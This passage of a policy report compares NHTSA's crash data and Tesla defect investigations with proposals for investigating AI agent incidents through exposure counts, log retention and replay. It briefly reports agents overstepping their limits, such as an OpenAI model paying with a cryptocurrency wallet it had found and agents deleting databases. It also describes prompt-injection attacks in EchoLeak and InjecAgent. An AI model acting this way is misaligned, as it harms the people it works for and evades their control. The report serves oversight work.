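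The rate depends even more on which events are counted than on the miles. Waymo's rate is about 5.6 per million miles for everything it must report to NHTSA, but 1.28 for crashes that a person would have reported to the police and 0.28 for those with an injury, according to Teoh and colleagues. An insurance study that Jang cites found 0.43 liability claims per million miles. These figures come from different years, but most of the twentyfold range is due to different definitions. A developer could quote whichever rate suited it, so a regulator for AI agents should define which events count before asking for a rate.

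Public data also can't tie most crashes to a particular software release. Jang found only three software versions named in the 648 reports, which listed about 99% of the crashes under one of them. The reports have no separate label for Waymo's August 2025 release, which made some cars drive past school buses, so an outsider could not have used them to compare crash rates before and after that release.

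### Robotaxis against human drivers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, employs Teoh and colleagues and paid for the study. The three researchers began with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and narrowed these to 977 incidents, then to 736 crashes. All three read the narratives and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported such a crash to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and counted both.

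Waymo was the only company that published its mileage in enough detail to calculate a rate. It had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers calculated the rate for human drivers from police records and government mileage estimates for the same urban areas. They left out motorways, where driverless Waymos did not yet operate.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
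|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phoenix** | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| **San Francisco** | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| **Los Angeles** | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| **Austin** | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| **All four** | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. Austin's result means very little because it is based on two crashes.

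Waymo and human drivers divided their miles differently among the cities, but this did not distort the total. At each city's human crash rate, people driving Waymo's miles there would have had about 192 crashes in all. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

The judgement about police reports is a bigger source of doubt. When Jang's AI model applied a similar test to comparable crashes, it counted 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, against 21.6% for the IIHS team. If the count of Waymo's driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, its rate would be about 1.6, or 61% below the human rate. The roads may differ too. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and the San Francisco urban area includes Oakland, where Waymo did not operate. These problems seem too small to remove Waymo's two-thirds advantage,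 but they could reduce it.

The average for human drivers also includes drunk and distracted ones. It's a fair standard for deciding whether robotaxis reduce harm overall, but a robotaxi can do better than that average and still have a defect, as the school bus incidents showed.

Waymo's own comparisons cover more driving. In June, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers over 220 million miles, and 82% fewer in which an air bag inflated. By the end of June 2026, the first figure had risen to 95%, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The air bag figure, 357 fewer crashes, is much less sensitive to chance because Waymo had nearly 80 crashes of that kind.

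*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo's researchers matched the human figures to the types of vehicle and road and to the places where Waymo drives. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it also makes the work easier to check by publishing files that give the miles for each location and list the crashes by their federal report numbers, as its release notes describe (Waymo, 2025). The insurers' study found a smaller advantage, but it covered earlier years and less serious crashes.

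Tesla's comparisons are much weaker, according to the senators' letter, which draws on a Reuters investigation. Three choices make Tesla look better. It compared its own crashes in which an air bag inflated with national figures for crashes that ended in a tow, a broader category. It compared its fairly new cars with the whole US fleet, which is older. And it counted crashes as involving its driver assistance only if the system was on within five seconds of the crash. The senators want NHTSA to collect mileage and the methods behind public safety claims. NHTSA has described its order as an early warning of defects, not a basis for comparing companies.

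Some comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers don't require mileage data. If we assume that a car's chance of being hit from behind depends mainly on how much it is on the road, then the ratio of times it hits another vehicle from behind to times it is hit shows how prone it is to hit others. For human drivers the ratio is 1 by construction, since each rear-end collision has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. Jang found a ratio of 0.12 for driverless cars in the more serious collisions, or roughly one strike for every eight times another driver hit them. The assumption would fail if driverless cars braked so abruptly that they were hit more often, though Jang found no sign of this in how they were moving when hit.

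### What to count for agents

Tasks, hours and tool calls are all plausible units of exposure for agents, but they can give opposite answers. Suppose a support agent handles many short requests and a coding agent handles fewer long ones. All the figures are invented:

| | Support agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | 10 million | 1 million |
| **Hours** | 0.33 million | 1 million |
| **Tool calls** | 50 million | 100 million |
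| **Serious events** | 20 | 10 |
| **Events per million tasks** | 2 | 10 |
| **Events per million hours** | 60 | 10 |
| **Events per million tool calls** | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The coding agent is five times as dangerous per task, but the support agent is six times as dangerous per hour. Companies can also affect the count of each unit. Faster chips reduce the hours an agent runs without changing what it does, and a developer can increase the number of tool calls by splitting one action into several.

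A better measure would count the occasions on which the event could have happened. NHTSA did this when it asked Waymo how often its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. Each event on the five-day list proposed earlier would then have a denominator of its own:

| Event | Exposure | Who can usually count it |
|---|---|---|
| **Entering another party's system** | Tasks with access to the internet | Whoever hosts the agent |
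| **Deleting or altering live data** | Tool calls with permission to change live data | Deployer |
| **Spending money** | Tasks with access to a means of payment | Deployer |
| **Sending out confidential data** | Tasks with both confidential data and a way to send it | Deployer |
| **Disabling monitoring** | Monitored tasks | Whoever runs the monitor |

This method works less well when an agent obtains a power nobody gave it. OpenAI's model paid with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found, so its task would not have been counted among those with access to a means of payment. A regulator should therefore also collect the total number of tasks, a crude measure that covers every event.

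Even with good counts, serious events may be too rare to show quickly that a new version is worse. The imaginary developer from the discussion of reporting triggers has agents that carry out 100 million tasks a month, attempt something unauthorised in one task in 1,000 and cause 20 serious events a month. A new version that receives 5% of the work for a week handles about 1.2 million tasks. The developer should expect about 0.2 serious events at the old rate and 0.5 if the new version is twice as dangerous, so it would probably see none in either case. But its controls would block about 1,150 attempts at the old rate and 2,300 at double the rate, a difference that would be easy to detect. Blocked attempts are a useful early warning only if they rise and fall with serious events, and a regulator should check this as the data accumulates.

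The error over Austin's miles could easily recur with agents. A new version may be doing most of the current work even though it has a small share of all the tasks a developer's agents have ever done. Dividing current tasks among versions by their all-time shares would undercount each new version's tasks and make it look dangerous. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month, place and type of supervision. The equivalent for agents is a monthly count of tasks by exact version, kind of deployment and whether a person approved the actions.

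The developer often holds some of these figures and the deployer the rest. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the company with the best data on a deployed AI system usually also has an interest in the result. They want such companies to disclose how their studies defined events and built comparisons, but they don't reject the studies. Experience with self-driving cars suggests that voluntary disclosure isn't enough, since researchers could calculate a rate for Waymo but for none of its competitors. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), IIHS president David Harkey said that the federal data "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". A duty to report exposure would be easier to meet for agents than for cars, because software can count tasks and permissions without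 storing what the customer wrote.

Human benchmarks will be much harder to find for AI agents than for cars. Police have recorded car crashes for decades, but nobody keeps a comparable record of employees who delete the wrong database, so for most agents a regulator will have to compare each version with the previous one.

### What incident databases can show

Public databases of AI incidents can't supply these rates, even though several contain percentages that look like them. Kumar and colleagues collected 602 candidates for their Agent Incident Registry from 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates. Each record needs a source they could retrieve and a supporting quotation. This establishes that somebody reported the event, but not that every detail is true. One person assigned the labels and another could see them while checking, so it is unclear how often two people working separately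 would have agreed. Kumar and colleagues disclose as a conflict of interest that their employer sells security products for agents.

Such percentages can easily mislead when groups of records come from different sources. Among the registry's records in which a generative AI agent acted, somebody suffered a real consequence in 8% of cases involving simple assistants, 24% involving semi-autonomous agents and 54% involving fully autonomous ones. This rise does not by itself show that autonomy makes agents more harmful, because many of the records on assistants come from researchers who reported a weakness before anyone had exploited it, while most of those on fully autonomous agents describe attacks or failures that had already happened. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every group had the same mix of sources, they got 42%, 34% and 45%, with no steady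 rise, though some of the subgroups behind these figures are tiny.

The total depends just as heavily on who publishes the reports. Real harm occurred in 24% of these agent records, but the share rises to 40% without the ten websites that supplied the most records. The registry also lacks most of what an exposure measure would need. It doesn't record how much tool access the agent had in any event, and for 390 of the 487 records the sources don't show whether the agent's safeguards worked.

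Other databases count different things, so their totals are not comparable. The AI Incident Database groups public reports by incident, while the OECD's monitor gathers news stories and includes hazards that have not yet caused harm. AIAAIC also lists controversies. The MIT AI Incident Tracker reclassifies records from the AI Incident Database, so agreement between those two is not independent confirmation.

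These collections are more useful for learning what can go wrong. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that a tool returns. The registry includes failures that involved no attacker, such as agents running destructive commands or publishing material nobody had asked them to publish. A developer that relied on InjecAgent alone would not test for the kind of failure that destroyed the database on Replit.

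## Opening an investigation and obtaining the evidence

In March 2026 NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) began an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million Teslas, based on nine crashes, with no complaints from owners. ODI suspects that Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 driver assistance system, fails to warn drivers when fog, dust or glare blinds its cameras. ODI had already spent 17 months on a preliminary evaluation, and much of the work since has been getting records from Tesla. Anyone investigating an AI agent would also depend on its developer for records, which the developer might have deleted after 30 days.

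### Where cases come from

Complaints are only one source of leads. In 2019, according to NHTSA, ODI received more than 125,000 service bulletins and field reports, in which dealers or company staff describe problems in vehicles already sold. One ODI division searches manufacturers' data for statistical outliers, while other divisions each monitor particular manufacturers and read the complaints about them. Manufacturers that recall vehicles abroad must report the recall within five working days if they sell substantially similar vehicles in the United States. Employees can report faults confidentially, and the law protects them from being fired for doing so.

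Recent inquiries into Tesla began in different ways. Four crash reports under the Standing General Order prompted the one on poor visibility. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) lists 44 complaints behind PE25012, an investigation of traffic violations by cars using FSD. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes the audit query the agency opened that day into how Tesla had certified the car. A few weeks later, a member of the public filed a defect petition, a formal request for an investigation, with three links to videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes the petition, which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools.

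The corresponding list for the poor-visibility case, NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026), is empty. A driver who hits something in thick fog will probably blame the fog, so ODI might never have heard of these crashes if no one had been required to report them. Users of AI agents may make the same mistake, for example by blaming an employee when an agent corrupts a firm's accounts.

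Before opening a case, an ODI investigator looks for more evidence on vehicle auction sites and in NHTSA's crash databases. The investigator also checks comparable vehicles and reviews how ODI treated similar faults. NHTSA sets no minimum number of complaints for opening a case, because ODI weighs the frequency of a fault against its severity.

On ODI's generic grid, a fault that can kill without warning is in the yellow zone even at the lowest frequency. This matters here because nine crashes are very few among millions of cars and ODI suspects a missing warning. ODI counts incidents together only if they appear to share a fault and a consequence.

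A regulator could use the same grid for agents with one change. A driver has to notice a fault before the impact, but people can sometimes undo what an agent has done, so the regulator should ask whether anyone would notice before the damage became permanent. An agent that deletes a recently backed-up database would then rank below one that alters hospital records unnoticed for months, even though the deletion looks more dramatic.

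### Missed targets and fewer staff

NHTSA aims to complete a preliminary evaluation within eight months and an engineering analysis within 18. Its earlier targets were stricter, and it nearly always missed them. In *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process*, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2023) examined 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 and found that 26 had missed their targets, as had seven of eight from 2021.

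| | Target at the time | Average, 2018–19 sample | Average, 2021 sample | Target now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Preliminary evaluation** | 120 days | 617 days | 296 days | 8 months |
| **Engineering analysis** | 365 days | 1,001 days | 307 days | 18 months |
| **Recall query** | 120 days | 488 days | none in sample | 8 months |
| **Defect petition** | 120 days | 339 days | 175 days | 4 months |

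The 2021 investigations look shorter than the older ones partly because half of them were still open when the auditors counted the days. Eleven of the 27 older investigations were also still open. The average preliminary evaluation in both samples would have been late even under today's targets.

ODI's staff blamed delays on heavy correspondence, internal approvals and slow exchanges with manufacturers. They also said they prioritized cooperative relationships with manufacturers. In one case, ODI agreed to an extension in April 2021 but did not draft the memo recording it until October. The auditors also found poor record-keeping. The score that ODI uses to set priorities was missing from 41% of its records on potential defects, including some about fires and fuel leaks.

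Hiring did not lead to more investigations. ODI grew from 54 employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but from 2018 to 2021 it opened an average of 17 preliminary evaluations and four engineering analyses a year, slightly fewer than before. The extra staff may still have helped with the informal talks that often lead to recalls.

NHTSA has since shrunk by 30%, from a peak of 790 employees in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). These figures cover the whole agency, so ODI may have lost a larger or smaller share. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025) reported that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said his department had cut no safety-critical employees.

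### Nine crashes in poor visibility

Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone. It also added "degradation detection", software intended to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and alert the driver.

On 28 November 2023 a Tesla using FSD was involved in a fatal crash in poor visibility. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an update to the detection software the next day. The timing suggests the crash prompted the update, though NHTSA hasn't said so. ODI opened its preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, citing this crash and three others.

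ODI had identified nine crashes by the time it closed the evaluation. Seven came from media reports or reports filed under the order, and two came from Tesla. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that, in the crashes ODI reviewed, the system did not detect ordinary conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes like these, in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

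Tesla told ODI that the updated software might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which implies that it would not have helped in the other six.

Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged. ODI believes this may have led to under-reporting, so nine is a minimum. ODI also can't calculate a reliable frequency, one of the two quantities on its grid. An agent's developer would have the same problem if its logs didn't label each task with the version and permissions in use. After an agent deleted one database, the developer could not easily search for other deletions. These labels are easier to add when the software writes the log than to reconstruct later.

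ODI narrowed its description of the suspected defect over time. In 2024 it was FSD's failure to detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026 it was the detection software's failure to recognise that the cameras were impaired and warn the driver. The narrower description is better for an investigator. Tesla could answer the broader one by pointing out that people also drive badly in fog, but that doesn't answer the narrower one, because people usually know when they can't see.

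ODI upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. The preliminary evaluation had taken more than twice as long as NHTSA's current target. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the new stage, added six recent incidents for analysis. In it, ODI wrote that it still did not know when Tesla had sent out the updated software or which cars had it.

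That gap is remarkable because ODI had asked 16 months earlier for the date and version of every relevant change. Tesla may not have answered fully, or ODI may not have pressed for an answer. Outsiders can't tell which, because nearly all of the 55 documents in the public file were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *NHTSA investigates Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature* (2026).

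### What ODI asks a manufacturer for

ODI obtains most of its evidence by letter. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), sent 19 days after the preliminary evaluation opened, contained seven questions. ODI asked Tesla how far its cars had driven in each mode since 2016, and about every crash in poor visibility it knew of. For each crash, ODI asked for the software version, the speed at impact, the number of alerts, and the time between the last alert and the crash.

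NHTSA sent the second letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), on 2 July, 15 weeks after the upgrade. It has 24 questions, many about Tesla's internal reasoning. Tesla had already handed over a document called "Radar Saves Us", and ODI asked for the emails, meeting notes, test records and software tickets connected with it. The title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but the title alone isn't evidence of what the company concluded.

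ODI also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It requested counts of the detection software's correct detections, false alarms and misses, with ten randomly selected training examples of each condition. Random selection makes it harder for a company to send only its best cases, though Tesla would still select the examples itself.

Some of the instructions would need little change in a request to an AI developer. Tesla had to provide each document's original date, author and editing history, which can help establish when the company learned of a problem. If it withheld a document as legally privileged, it had to list the document and explain why. ODI also defined the product as all versions of FSD ever used on public roads in the United States, so Tesla can't end the inquiry by replacing the version involved in a crash.

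A week before the 12 August deadline, Tesla asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the 24 questions, and ODI agreed the next day, as NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records. The eight questions included requests for the details of every crash, all of Tesla's tests and all of its design changes, and the answers were due on 23 September. As of early December 2026, the engineering analysis remains open, and NHTSA has announced no recall from it. If ODI meets its 18-month target, it will finish by September 2027, almost four years after the fatal crash.

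ODI has been just as patient in the investigation of traffic violations. Tesla's answers were originally due on 19 January 2026. Electrek (2026) reported that a week before the deadline, Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could manage about 300 a day. Tesla was also answering requests in other investigations, and called the volume "unduly burdensome". At that rate the review would take 28 working days, so an extension to 23 February was reasonable. But NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) shows that ODI granted more time on 20 February, and two more memos followed in March.

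Tesla faces the same daily penalty for late answers as Waymo did. If NHTSA treated one late answer as a single violation, a six-week delay would cost Tesla at most about $1.2 million. That is little for a company of its size, and an extension removes even that risk. A regulator for AI agents could instead publish the interim answers it had, or presume the answer least favorable to the company until the company responded. This presumption would be harsh on small deployers with few staff, so it should apply only to large companies that keep the relevant records.

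ODI can also question rival manufacturers. In 2021 it asked 12 other carmakers about their driver assistance systems as part of its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. The answers help investigators distinguish a fault in one product from a limit of the technology. If every camera system fails to recognise glare, a different design may be necessary, but if only one fails, its maker has evidently not solved a problem that others have. Rivals are unlikely to welcome the work, and their data may not be comparable, since a company that records more of its crashes will look worse.

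### Who has the crash data

A car's event data recorder can show whether the driver braked, but not how the software interpreted the scene. To find that out, ODI asked Tesla for camera video, logs of the messages between the car's electronic units, and graphics of the path that FSD had planned. It also asked for a recreation of what the driver would have seen on the car's screen. Much of this is in formats that only the manufacturer can readily interpret, and some may exist only on its servers.

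The public usually has to accept the company's summary. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in which Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was on, but the company had redacted the details.

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows why it matters whether anyone besides the manufacturer has a copy of the crash data. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. The car sent data about the crash to Tesla soon afterwards, but Tesla told the plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, that it didn't have the data. The plaintiffs' expert then recovered it from a chip in the wrecked car, and Tesla acknowledged that its servers had held a copy all along, the *Washington Post* reported in August 2025. Tesla denied hiding it on purpose. That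 month a federal jury found the company partly responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

The plaintiffs could test Tesla's statement because the wreck still contained the evidence. An agent running in its developer's data centre leaves no such physical evidence. A regulator could therefore require the developer to send it a hash of the relevant logs within a day of learning about an incident. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and recomputing it gives a different code if anybody has altered the file. The regulator would receive no private data, but the developer could no longer edit the logs unnoticed or claim that they had never existed. A hash can't prove that the logs were complete to begin with, so the investigator could also compare them with records from the deployer or from the system that the agent entered.

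### The records an agent leaves

Ezell and colleagues divide the evidence about an agent incident into activity logs, system documentation and access, and tool information. Different parties hold this evidence for different lengths of time.

| | Activity logs | System documentation and access | Tool information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it includes** | Prompts, outside data, written reasoning, actions, and the inputs and outputs of each software component | Exact version, settings, change logs, training methods and, in severe cases, use of the model itself | Tool version, requests and errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before and after |
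| **Who has it** | Whoever hosts the agent, often the developer | The developer, and the deployer for software it added | The deployer, the tool's supplier and sometimes the user |
| **How long it lasts** | At Anthropic in 2025, 30 days by default and up to two years after a detected breach of its usage policies | Usually as long as the developer chooses | As long as each holder chooses, but the tool's state may change within seconds |
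| **Main objection** | Privacy | Trade secrets and theft of the model | Passwords and other customers' data |

The EchoLeak attack shows why investigators need several kinds of evidence. In this attack, a hidden instruction in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot disclose confidential data. Microsoft's public notices described what could happen but not why the agent complied. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's text from its user's request, or it may have identified the text as malicious and followed it anyway. An activity log that included the model's reasoning would help investigators tell which happened, though the reasoning may be misleading. The change log would help them judge whether Microsoft's fix dealt with the general weakness or only with emails like the one the researchers used.

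Under these retention periods, logs of undetected incidents disappear sooner than logs of incidents that developers already know about. OpenAI could discover the Medicare breach weeks later because it still had records of its internal runs. If it had deleted them after 30 days, the evidence might have been gone before anyone looked for it.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation becomes necessary. They would also keep logs longer where mistakes are more likely or more harmful, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can use someone's shopping account. They don't propose a number of days, but a regulator might reasonably require 90 days for full logs and a year for a limited record of versions, permissions, and the time and type of each action. The limited record would often be enough to find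 other affected customers, and it contains much less of what people wrote.

Privacy is the most serious objection to keeping full logs. These logs can contain medical questions, business plans and messages from people who never agreed to use an agent. A large archive is also an attractive target for thieves. Ezell and colleagues would put only redacted or non-sensitive parts in an incident report and give investigators more complete logs on request. Encryption would help, particularly if neither the developer's ordinary staff nor the regulator could open a log without recording a reason.

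Customers who have an agreement that the developer will store nothing should keep the logs themselves for the same period. Ezell and colleagues argue that strict eligibility rules for these agreements could reduce some incidents, such as deliberate misuse. But a bank or hospital may want such an agreement because its data is sensitive, and an agent could do particular harm there.

Developers will object more strongly to giving outsiders access to a model, because anyone who copies its weights has stolen the product and possibly a dangerous capability. Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators could work on the developer's premises or through a restricted interface, with technical help from the company. In most cases an investigator needs only to run the version that failed, which doesn't require taking a copy away.

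Tool information may be the hardest to collect, because nobody has all of it. A log of an agent using a web browser may consist of screenshots, which won't show whether the user or the agent agreed to a website's data policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues would ask users to volunteer such details. That may work for a user who has lost money, but not for one who gave the agent more access than an employer allowed. A regulator would need a power like NHTSA's to demand records from every company involved, including suppliers whose tools worked correctly.

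### Why an agent may not repeat what it did

An investigator who gives the same agent the same task may see it behave flawlessly, partly because of chance. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks among them at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. Even if the developer saves the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, a rerun may still turn out differently because of small differences in how a busy server does its arithmetic.

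Small differences matter more in a long task. If an agent has a 99% chance of repeating its earlier choice at each of 200 steps, its chance of repeating the whole sequence is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13%. After one different choice, it may read different files, receive different answers and never reach the action that caused the harm.

The agent's surroundings also change. The agent may have deleted a database, an attacker may have taken down a web page, or an online shop may have changed its prices. The developer may also have replaced the model, and the deployer may have edited the standing instructions without keeping the old ones.

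Investigators can avoid much of this by starting just before the harmful action instead of from the beginning. They give the model everything it had received up to that point and replace the live tools with a simulation that returns the recorded answers. They can then run the next step many times. If the agent deletes the database in 30 of 1,000 runs, the estimated failure rate is 3%, which is more useful than reproducing the failure once. They can also remove one instruction and see whether the rate falls.

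This works only if the new run stays close to the old one. If the agent asks a question it didn't ask before, the log contains no answer, and investigators have to invent one or use a saved copy of the real system. They also need enough runs to catch rare failures. A failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 runs, and investigators would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

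A developer and deployer would therefore have to preserve:

- the exact model, with the software and instructions around it;
- everything the model received at each step, including anything it had stored in memory;
- the temperature, the seed and other settings;
- each tool's version and its complete responses;
- the agent's permissions, and a copy of the affected system from before the event, if one exists.

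The model is the evidence most likely to be missing in a year's time. Companies have reason to retire old versions, because running them takes up expensive hardware, but storing one costs little by comparison. A developer should have to keep every version it has deployed, in a form it can run again, for at least as long as an investigation could last. Backups of the affected system will often exist anyway, since firms make them to recover from ordinary failures.

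A saved case would also make it much easier to compare rival products than it is with cars. ODI has to ask other manufacturers for their records, and they may not have measured the same thing. An investigator of agents could run the same case on several developers' models within days. If most of the models delete the database, the investigator should look first at the instructions or permissions, but if only one does, at that model and its training. The comparison would not be perfectly fair, because the deployer may have written its instructions with one model in mind.

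### Eighteen months is too long for a first answer

An engineering analysis that finishes on time can end 26 months after the preliminary evaluation began. Developers now replace their leading models within months, so on that timetable the regulator could announce its finding about an agent several versions later, too late to protect anyone from the version that failed.

The finding might still be useful, because developers reuse data, training methods and software from one version to the next, and a fault can carry over with them. For example, ODI suspects that Tesla's detection software fails to detect or warn of poor visibility both in its original form and after the update. An investigation of an agent should likewise cover a whole family of models, and the developer should have to show that a new model doesn't have the old fault.

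Much of the time in the Tesla case was spent on correspondence. ODI took 15 weeks to send its second request, and more than six of the 18 months had passed by the time the last answers were due. Most of the reasons the inspector general gave for earlier delays also involved correspondence and approvals. Engineering tests on cars take time, and a regulator that hurries may blame the wrong component. But a developer could have the standard evidence about an agent ready in advance, because its software can collect most of it automatically.

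A regulator for agents could therefore set separate deadlines. It might require the saved evidence within a week, then take a month to establish whether the current version still does the same thing, and up to six months to explain why. These periods are guesses, and a case involving several companies could easily take longer. The one-month answer matters most to other customers, who need to know whether to switch off the agent they are using. If the developer releases a new version in the meantime, investigators can run the saved case on it too.

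## Establishing the cause when software and people both played a part

In August 2021 ODI began investigating Teslas that had hit stationary emergency vehicles while Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver assistance system, was on. The drivers were supposed to be watching the road, so their inattention was one obvious cause. But people may also stop watching because a system steers well for hours. In June 2022 ODI upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22002, and set out to explore whether Autopilot made crashes more likely by "undermining the effectiveness of the driver's supervision", according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). AI agents can raise the same problem in the reverse order, when people set up a task badly and the agent then makes things worse.

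### How ODI sorted 956 crashes

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes ODI's review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. Investigators examined camera video, event data recorders and data logs for 446 crashes from 2018 to August 2022. For the other 510, reported under the Standing General Order over the following year, ODI relied mainly on Tesla's narratives and had video and logs for only some.

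| | 2018 to August 2022 | August 2022 to August 2023 | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Front of the Tesla hit something in its path** | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| **Car lost grip on a slippery road** | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| **Driver apparently switched off automatic steering by accident** | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| **Test version of Full Self-Driving** | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| **Other** | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
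| **Excluded: another vehicle at fault** | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
| **Excluded: Autopilot unrelated or not fully on** | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| **Excluded: indeterminate** | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
| **All** | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

ODI excluded 377 crashes, or 39%, including 15 of the 29 fatal ones. It excluded almost the same share of each sample, so its reliance on Tesla's narratives apparently made little difference to how many crashes it kept. Leaving out crashes that were another driver's fault is reasonable when the suspected defect is poor supervision, but it is already a judgement about cause. If a car swerves in front of a Tesla whose driver isn't watching, both drivers may have contributed. Someone investigating AI agents would likewise have to decide whether to exclude incidents in which an attacker tricked the agent.

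NHTSA attributes 14 deaths and 49 injuries to the 211 frontal crashes. Its table lists all 49 injuries under the earlier 143 crashes and has no injury count for the later 68, so the true number of injuries is probably higher.

### What the drivers could have seen

For 109 of the earlier frontal crashes, ODI could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. In 59 of them it was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for more than ten. A car at 65 mph travels about 475 feet in five seconds, which is normally enough distance to stop. The hazard was visible for less than two seconds in only eight crashes.

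ODI also had records of what the driver did in 135 crashes. In 82% of them the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet these drivers had met Tesla's criteria for staying engaged, so Autopilot's checks had failed to detect that they were not paying enough attention.

These figures are good evidence that the drivers were inattentive, but weaker evidence that Autopilot caused the inattention. Drivers who looked up in time aren't in the sample, because they didn't crash. Any collection of crashes into visible obstacles would include many drivers who braked late, with or without Autopilot. A direct test would compare drivers' attention with the system on and off, but NHTSA's summary of the investigation doesn't include one.

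Reported crash rates couldn't settle the question either, and ODI declined to rely on a simple comparison of them because carmakers learn of crashes in different ways. Tesla mostly receives data from crashes in which an air bag or similar device fired, and air bags inflate in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Most of the other carmakers that ODI asked learn of crashes mainly from customers' claims.

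### Foreseeable misuse

ODI instead compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems. It tested those systems and found that a driver could adjust the steering by hand, after which lane centring resumed by itself. Autopilot resisted the driver's hand and then switched its steering off, which could discourage drivers from staying involved. In 55 of the earlier crashes, the driver had apparently switched off the steering without realising it while the car continued to control its speed, and 43 of these cars crashed less than five seconds later. ODI also objected to the name "Autopilot", since rivals used words such as "assist" that imply the driver is still involved. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that drivers could use very freely.

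NHTSA concluded that the weak controls could lead to "foreseeable driver disengagement" and avoidable crashes. Misuse is foreseeable when a manufacturer can predict that ordinary customers will do it. ODI found that drivers reacted late across all of Tesla's hardware versions and in varied circumstances. If many people make the same mistake with a product, replacing one of them with another won't prevent it, but changing the product might. The other makers' systems suggested that a different design was feasible. On this argument, the driver's inattention is a cause of the crash but also partly an effect of the design.

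Tesla conceded much of this in December 2023, when it filed a recall, though NHTSA later questioned whether the recall was adequate. Tesla concluded that Autopilot's controls may, in certain circumstances, be insufficient for a system that requires constant supervision. But the published summary of the recall still describes the problem as a failure to prevent "driver misuse". Tesla could therefore accept a duty to strengthen its controls without accepting that its drivers had behaved properly.

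The argument for holding a manufacturer responsible for a customer's misuse is convincing only if the misuse is predictable and a practical change would reduce it. Otherwise, a manufacturer might have to answer for every careless customer. Misuse of many AI agents meets both conditions. If an agent asks its user to approve 200 actions a day, most users will probably stop reading the requests, and a developer can foresee this. Asking only before actions that are hard to undo would make users more likely to read each request. A user who approved a disastrous deletion without reading the request would have contributed to it, and so would the developer whose agent asked for approval so often.

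### How to test a causal claim

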